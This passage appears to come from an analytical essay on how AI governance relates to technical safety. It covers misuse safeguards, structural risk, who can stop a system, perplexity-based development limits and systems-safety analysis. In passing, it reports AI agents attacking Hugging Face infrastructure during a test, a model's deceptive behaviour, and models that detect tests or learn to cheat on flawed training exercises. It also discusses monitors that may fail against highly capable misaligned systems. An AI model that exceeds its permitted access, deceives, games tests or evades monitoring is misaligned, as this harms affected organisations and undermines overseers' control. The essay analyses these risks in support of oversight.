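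Narayanan and Kapoor also make exceptions. They say models should refuse to make sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first put sexual images made without an adult's consent in the same group, but corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. Many developers therefore make their models refuse to produce any nude images. Users lose much less from that than they would if models refused to write emails, so the best place for a safeguard depends partly on how many harmless uses it blocks.

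Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objects that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it. A general rule for or against either kind doesn't help. His point is especially strong for agents. When agents attacked Hugging Face, no criminal was hiding his purpose from them, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their argument is weaker for accidents than for misuse. The surrounding system still mattered, since ChatGPT's instructions and software could make OpenAI's models much less likely to break into infrastructure.

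The argument's conclusion also doesn't establish a need for governance on its own, because building an email filter is an engineering task, just as building a model is. Governance becomes necessary when somebody has to pay for the filter. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the rest of society bears large costs for such defences while developers keep the profits from beneficial uses, and that the law has no good way to make developers pay a share.

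They also think developers have too little reason to look for some dangers. If Northmoor found that Tern could help with every stage of an attack, and couldn't fix this by changing the model, it would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a dangerous tool. Not looking would be easier, so they want outsiders to lead this kind of testing.

Someone can think that governance is essential and still oppose licensing, which would give officials the power to block a model. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limits on releases would gain a few months at most, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. They would rather help schools, hospitals and power companies find and fix their weaknesses, though they admit that this would require many public bodies to work together, which the American government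 does badly.

### Harm without a faulty system or a bad actor

Dafoe's idea of structural risk provides another argument for governance. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, recommend looking for the pressures that push people into dangerous choices, as well as for accidents and misuse. Their argument is that:

1. Competition and career pressure can lead competent, well-meaning people to take risks.
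2. If one person refuses, someone else under the same pressure may take the risk instead.
3. Reducing the danger therefore requires changing the pressure, for example through laws or agreements.

"Thinking About Risks From AI" compares the problem to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking who set it off. The mathematical model in "Racing to the Precipice" illustrates a similar point, since its teams all want to avoid a disaster but still cut their precautions.

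On one account, Europe's interlocking railway timetables helped turn a crisis into the First World War by forcing governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians dispute how much this mattered, but in this account the trains worked as their operators intended. AI could have a similar effect if it helped a country find its enemy's hidden missiles and submarines. The enemy might then strike first in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons, even if neither side used AI in the fighting.

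Their other main example involves a single company, Uber. One of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigations found that the car's vision system, which commentators had first blamed, detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

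*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, objects to treating structural risk as a separate category. It argues that incentives can contribute to almost any accident or misuse, and that the Uber crash involved incompetence as well as incentives. It therefore makes little sense, on this view, to ask what share of AI risk is structural and assign that share to governance researchers. In a later comment, the post's main author calls the category unnecessary and confusing because failures often involve a mixture of malice, incompetence and bad incentives.

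Calling a problem "structural" may also excuse people too easily, such as whoever at Uber decided to switch off the brake. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah remarks that the word suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

These are good objections to the label, but the argument's conclusion doesn't depend on the label. Regulators can punish a negligent company and also change the incentives that made negligence attractive. The self-driving industry provides some evidence that this works. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo, which was cautious, had the best safety results, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They contrast this with social media, where harms are much harder to trace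 to a particular product and companies have had less reason to be careful.

### Being able to stop a system

OpenAI could have stopped its agents weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. Rikard Rosenbacke and three co-authors use the incident in *Who Can Say No?*, an October 2026 preprint, to help explain the difference between technical and institutional control. Technical control concerns whether people can in fact monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. From this distinction, the argument follows:

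1. An off switch does nothing until somebody uses it.
2. People may not use it if they don't know about the problem, lack the authority to act, depend on those who want to continue, or have too little time.
3. Engineers can build a perfect switch without removing any of these obstacles.
4. A perfect switch therefore doesn't guarantee control.

Lacking just one condition, such as information, authority, independence or time, can be enough to prevent action. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage lacked information, the Safety Advisory Group lacks a veto and full independence, and Apollo had little time to test Astra. Robodebt lasted four years even though officials could turn off the software.

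The collapse of Credit Suisse over a weekend in 2023 suggests that the four conditions may not be enough either. The Swiss financial regulator had expressed concerns about the bank for years and used many of its broad powers, but never the strongest. Rosenbacke and his co-authors therefore add that people with the power to stop a system must answer for failing to use it.

One proposal is for companies to say publicly who can stop a system, and whether that person has ever used the power or tested it with outsiders watching. Companies would also publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Neither number measures safety, but a growing gap between them would be a sign that the checks were falling behind. Three of its authors work on tools for reviewing deployment decisions, so they have an interest in the proposal, but the distinction between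 the two kinds of control is sound regardless.

Rosenbacke and his co-authors concede that institutional control depends on technical control, which is the best objection to their view. Nobody can stop a system that they can't see or that resists shutdown, and written procedures are useless if the system acts faster than people can respond. They answer that letting such a system run is itself a decision to give up control, and that two people should have to approve it beforehand. The rule is sensible, but it works only if engineers can recognise such a system before anyone switches it on.

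### Casper's case for institutions

Stephen Casper's 2025 essay *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* argues that AI safety should prioritize institutions. Casper expects a long series of problems, whereas many people who work on AI safety expect a decisive moment when humanity will either succeed or fail. He reasons that powerful new technologies have usually spread, and that once advanced AI does, some developers will be reckless or malicious. Alignment methods won't help with developers who don't use them.

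Judging from past wars and engineering disasters, Casper thinks it very unlikely that the people who cause an AI catastrophe will have been following the best safety practices of their time. He also compares AI with nuclear technology, which reliably does what its users want, whether that is producing electricity or destroying cities. The danger of nuclear war remains because of the people and institutions that control the weapons. He would therefore concentrate on building government expertise, making companies more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

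In the comments on the essay, one reader replies that good safety equipment is useful even if some biology laboratories are careless. The reader thinks one group should invent equipment for handling dangerous viruses, while others persuade laboratories to use it and argue against the riskiest research. Casper agrees that alignment methods are worth having, but thinks AI companies give them more attention than their usefulness justifies. He adds that existing methods are probably good enough.

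That last claim looks doubtful after the Hugging Face attack and the deceptive behaviour that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra. But Casper can point out that the attack was partly an institutional failure.

He also suspects that the focus on alignment suits AI companies. If the main danger is that AI will disobey, the public should fear the AI rather than its owners. Solving that problem could also earn the owners trillions of dollars and give them enough power to rival democratic institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor think the idea that a model can be safe in itself also appeals to companies, because they could test a model, declare it safe and accept liability only if their guarantees failed.

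Casper's suspicion fits some companies' recent behaviour better than others'. Amodei has asked for the government to have the power to block models, including Anthropic's, which is hard to explain as an attempt to keep attention on the technology. The suspicion fits Microsoft's draft code of conduct from September 2026 better. According to the preprint *Who Can Say No?*, the code forbids the company's models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning from human auditors, but does not specify who would order the shutdown. *Who Can Say No?* also found that no laboratory had yet described who outside the company could stop anything. Still, the companies' claims about alignment may be both convenient and true, so Casper's suspicion is a reason to check them, not evidence that they are wrong.

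### Whether the technical problem comes first

All institutions depend on people, and a sufficiently capable AI system might outwit them. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes a similar argument. Careful habits and good passwords protect a person from ordinary criminals, but not from a determined foreign intelligence service. Intelligence agencies use computer security, but they also try to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the enemy, which is roughly what alignment would do for AI.

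The group accepts that monitoring and other controls are useful while AI remains close to human ability, because they give people time to find better solutions. It doubts that these controls would work against a misaligned system far more capable than the people in charge of it. In that case, even excellent laws and honest regulators wouldn't help.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to discover badly behaved systems in unimportant jobs before trusting them with important ones. This is less reassuring now that models can often recognise tests, because a deceptive model could also behave well in its early jobs. But no model has yet defeated a well-run institution. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face only after staff had missed several chances to stop them.

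Even if the AI Futures Project is right, research on institutions can't wait until engineers solve alignment. Somebody has to stop developers from building a dangerous system in the meantime, and voluntary restraint may not be enough.

A simple calculation helps show where people disagree about priorities. Suppose a good outcome requires both that AI is aligned, with probability a, and that institutions prevent people from misusing it, with probability g. If the two are independent, the chance of a good outcome is a × g.

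| Starting point | Chance of a good outcome | Gain from raising a by 0.1 | Gain from raising g by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, g = 0.5 | 45% | 5 percentage points | 9 percentage points |
| a = 0.2, g = 0.5 | 10% | 5 percentage points | 2 percentage points |

If equal improvements take the same effort, somebody who shares Casper's confidence in alignment should therefore work on institutions, while somebody who thinks alignment is very difficult should work on alignment. The numbers are invented, but they show that people who agree that both problems matter can still disagree about which deserves more effort.

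### Problems, skills and communities

People sometimes conclude that because governance is a different problem, it needs different skills and therefore a separate research community. Each of these three claims needs its own support.

All four arguments support the claim that the problems differ. The clearest support is the distinction between having an off switch and having someone able to use it. The argument about context, by contrast, mainly separates work on the model from work on its surroundings. A comment on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gives the example of a metal rod in a car. The rod is equally safe whether or not a safety standard exists for it, but using it without a standard would be unwise. Engineers can measure the rod's strength, but somebody else may have to decide how strong it needs to be.

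The argument about incentives best supports the claim that governance and technical safety require different skills. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want more social scientists and historians to study AI, because many already study how wars and other bad outcomes can happen without anyone wanting them. Giving someone real authority to stop a system also requires knowledge of law and of how organisations work. The arguments about misuse and context support a more limited claim. To decide which customers may use Tern, Northmoor needs engineers who know what Tern can do as well as lawyers.

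None of these arguments shows that the research communities should be separate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that social scientists will need to work closely with technical experts. One of Casper's commenters points out that the communities already overlap. MIRI moved from alignment research to governance, and METR grew out of a research group founded by Paul Christiano, who is known for his alignment work.

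The argument about stopping a system does support separating the people who build it from the people who approve it. *Who Can Say No?* gives the example of NASA, where software that could endanger astronauts' lives goes to a separate team. The team is independent because it has its own managers and budget, but its members still have to understand the software.

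## Reasons against a sharp separation

Governance and technical safety depend on each other, which makes it harder to treat them as separate subjects. A legislator can order developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, but the order achieves little if nobody has built a reliable test. Engineers, in turn, work under an employer's deadlines, budget and goals, which affect what kind of model they produce.

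### Rules that nobody can check

In 2024, *Position* compared policy documents from the EU, the US and China with what AI researchers could do at the time. Several rules relied on tools that didn't exist. The EU required developers to notify the Commission when they trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report large training runs. But officials couldn't verify whether anyone was training a large model. The EU also required tests that followed "standardised protocols", although researchers had no tests for many risks. Chinese rules required recommendation services to stop "negative information", while users could still get around the training meant to control what a model wrote.

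Some of these gaps have narrowed. In 2024 few outside organisations could test a frontier model, but by 2026 both AISI and Apollo had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Astra also resisted jailbreaks much better than its predecessor. But testing has become harder because models now often detect that they are being tested.

The compute gap has narrowed least, since nobody has shown that controls built into chips would work at scale. Compute thresholds may also be getting worse at identifying powerful models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. If Kaplan counts operations as California's SB 53 does, a company could build models as capable as most of those and stay below the law's threshold.

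Better tools wouldn't solve every problem. The EU wants developers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data, but people disagree about what fairness means. Suppose a benefits office uses software to detect fraud in two groups of claimants. The office could require that the people it flags turn out to be guilty equally often in both groups. Or it could require that the software flag the same share of innocent people, and miss the same share of guilty ones, in both. If fraud is more common in one group, no imperfect detector can meet both requirements, so somebody has to choose between them.

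Officials also need to understand the technology they regulate. *Position* gives the example of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration didn't fully grasp its risks, so the agency wrongly classed it as low-risk and it escaped closer scrutiny. The agency had the legal power to refuse approval, but didn't know it had a reason to. AI regulators may have the same problem. *Position* cites American survey data from 2017 in which fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government and more than 65% went into industry.

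One reply is that many useful rules don't require anyone to measure how dangerous a model is. A law can protect whistleblowers, make companies pay for the harm they cause, or require them to name the person who can stop a release. Laws also often rely on rough measures. A blood-alcohol limit doesn't measure how badly somebody drives, but it still prevents accidents. A draft report for California called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", as quoted in Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*.

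This reply is good for rules about who decides and who pays, but weaker for licensing, because an agency can't sensibly approve or block a model without evidence about what the model can do. Even a simple waiting period needs a way to check compliance, and Tech Trenches found that Anthropic's training delay lacked one.

### Perplexity as a common limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity might help to fill one of these gaps.

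A language model learns in pretraining to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To measure perplexity, researchers give the model text that wasn't in its training data and record the probability it assigned to each token that came next. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Their product is 0.1. The perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.1, or about 2.15, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a perplexity of 1.

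Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, also called the loss. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n, which is about 0.77 in this example. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that OpenAI associates with different losses on its main test set. The perplexities in this table assume natural logarithms:

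| Loss | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Pachocki expects new abilities but doesn't know which |

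Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. Further limits would follow. He thinks AI could help produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that monitoring would improve as quickly.

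Perplexity has some advantages as a limit. Tests of dangerous abilities find only what their designers thought to look for, whereas a fall in perplexity can be a sign that a model may have abilities nobody has tested. Developers can also measure it before they turn the pretrained model into a product. Unlike a compute threshold, it reflects improvements in training methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for roughly this reason.

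The published figures also suggest that a limit could matter soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

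### How the limit could fail

The most serious weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Partly for this reason, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes OpenAI's disclosure but considers loss inadequate by itself. In the figures he used, as reported by IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

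Pachocki acknowledges this problem. Mint's *Explained* lists it among four weaknesses he describes, along with the difficulty of comparing laboratories. Laboratories are hard to compare partly because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose Northmoor's model divides a passage into 100 tokens and has an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 90. A rival's model predicts the whole passage equally well but divides it into 90 longer tokens, so its average loss is 1.00, and it wrongly looks weaker and further from crossing the limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this, but a model would still do better on text that resembled its training data.

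Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, because some text is unpredictable. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger jumps in ability as models approach that floor. A safety margin of 0.02 might therefore be generous today and much too small later.

Companies could also manipulate the number. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. The developer would lose almost nothing by doing this.

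An honest company might respond to the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which could make its models less safe. Reinforcement learning trains a model on exercises that reward success, and badly designed ones can reward cheating. Anthropic has thousands of these exercises and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Its recent models with more pretraining also did better on an automated test of misalignment. Lower scores are better on this test, and they ranged from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the models' growing awareness of tests complicates that comparison.

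Kaplan would combine perplexity with measures of a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also add outside evaluators and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one. His criticism applies more strongly to a limit based only on loss than to Pachocki's proposal, which already includes "other measurements". Several measures would be harder to manipulate than one, but companies would have more room to argue about which result should make them stop.

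Better mathematics won't settle the remaining questions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it would start. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that the proposal doesn't define the monitoring milestone or say who would verify it. Still, the proposal has already made a difference to disclosure. OpenAI published figures that help its competitors, thezvi called on Anthropic to do the same, and Anthropic published its own loss curve 12 days after OpenAI's.

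### How a company's choices affect its models

Institutions also affect technical results through the quality of reinforcement learning exercises. Suppose Northmoor has 3,000 exercises, and an engineer needs four hours to check whether a model could cheat on each one. Checking them all would take 12,000 hours, or almost seven engineers for a year. If Northmoor's managers assign two engineers for three months, the engineers can check about 225. Tern then learns from the other 2,775 unchecked, including any that reward cheating.

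A developer's goals affect the safety of its AI, as does its budget. OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o partly because users liked it. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face during a test that had weaker monitoring than the company's public products. Amodei claims more generally that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it.

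thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that he needs it to be true to justify Anthropic's strategy. If nobody knows how to align a system much more capable than people, a careful company with plenty of time could still build a dangerous one. Good management can prevent known mistakes, but it can't guarantee a scientific discovery.

Another reply is that engineers can judge a finished model without knowing how its developer is run. If Tern cheats in one test out of 50, the rate is the same whether a deadline or an honest mistake caused it. This is true of faults the tests can find, but a company too rushed to check its exercises may also have been too rushed to design good tests, and those tests could miss the fault.

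### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, gives a more general account of how technology and institutions interact in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), which treats safety as a problem of control. In her account, an accident happens when the people, rules and machines in a system fail to keep it within safe limits, which can occur even if every part works as intended. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is a likely example. Investigators thought its software had probably mistaken the jolt of the legs unfolding for a landing and switched off the engines. The legs and sensors had behaved normally, but nobody had made sure the software would ignore that signal.

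Leveson's method starts from a limit that the system must stay within. Analysts then ask who or what enforces the limit, what information the enforcer receives, and whether the enforcer's understanding of the system is accurate.

Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws seven lessons for AI from this tradition. Earlier, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Dobbe compared real AI failures with the categories that technical researchers used. They found that the categories described many of the problems, but that explaining how systems and their safeguards fail in practice also required looking at people and organisations. Laura Weidinger and co-authors applied a similar idea to testing in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). Most of the tests they reviewed covered only what a model can do,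 and they recommend also evaluating how people use it and how it affects society.

The hospital that found blood thinners missing from its discharge summaries can show how this works. Its limit is that no patient should go home with a summary that leaves out a drug they need. Suppose the problem developed like this:

- Northmoor updated Tern to write shorter answers because users preferred them.
- The software firm repeated its tests, which checked whether each statement in a summary was true. A summary with a missing drug could pass.
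- The hospital required a doctor to sign every draft. After hundreds of good drafts, doctors began to skim them, and managers praised wards that discharged patients quickly.
- Family doctors noticed some of the omissions and told the ward, which corrected those patients' records but didn't inform the software firm.

Before the update, Tern left out a drug in 1 summary in 200 and doctors caught 90% of the omissions, so 1 summary in 2,000 reached a patient with a drug missing. Afterwards, Tern left out a drug in 1 summary in 100 and doctors caught only half of the omissions, so 1 in 200 reached a patient with a drug missing. Tern's error rate had doubled, but the rate at which faulty summaries reached patients had risen tenfold. Northmoor's tests could have detected the doubling, but only somebody who studied the doctors could have found that they were catching a smaller share of the omissions.

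Some remedies are technical. The software firm could compare each draft with the hospital's prescription records and stop a doctor from signing until the two matched. Others are organisational, such as making Northmoor announce updates and sending family doctors' complaints to the firm. The hospital needs both, since a warning about a missing drug won't help if doctors learn to click past it.

Systems analysis has its own weaknesses. It is much easier after an accident, when investigators know which connections mattered. It also has no obvious stopping point, because investigators could also blame the hospital's funding or the politicians who set it. And it doesn't by itself produce a failure rate that a manager can compare with a limit. These are reasons to use it alongside ordinary testing, and to concentrate on people and organisations that could have enforced the limit.

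### When each side relies on the other

A strict division of labour also lets each group assume that the other has dealt with a problem. The EU's lawmakers required state-of-the-art tests and left experts to work out what those were. Pachocki suggested a measure and left the industry to work out the limit, the milestone and the means of verification. Both are reasonable first steps, but a policy that combined them would still set no limit. In the hospital example, the software firm relied on doctors to catch omissions, while the doctors assumed the firm had tested for them.

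There are good reasons to specialise, however. Few people could both design a reinforcement learning exercise and draft a liability law, and anyone who tried would probably do each worse. A tester who isn't also campaigning for a particular rule may find it easier to report an awkward result.

Even *Position*, which calls for the two fields to work together more closely, doesn't propose that everyone do both jobs. It suggests that technical researchers advise governments part-time, join standards bodies or take policy fellowships, though it acknowledges that this may mean lower pay or a longer wait for tenure. Standards bodies especially need independent experts, because they rely heavily on people from the industry whose duties they help define.

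Calling every failure a governance failure is also dangerous. If the hospital's inquiry blamed only workload and poor communication, the software firm's engineers might never have to explain why they didn't test for missing drugs. A company could likewise treat flawed training exercises as a problem of culture and give it to a policy team that can't read the code, leaving nobody responsible for the exercises themselves.

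Leveson's approach can avoid this if each person who enforces a limit has a specific duty. The software firm's chief engineer would be responsible for the omission test, and the hospital's medical director for making sure doctors had enough time to read the drafts. Each would also have to tell the other in writing what they hadn't checked. The medical director would then know, before the tool reached the wards, that nobody had tested it for missing drugs.
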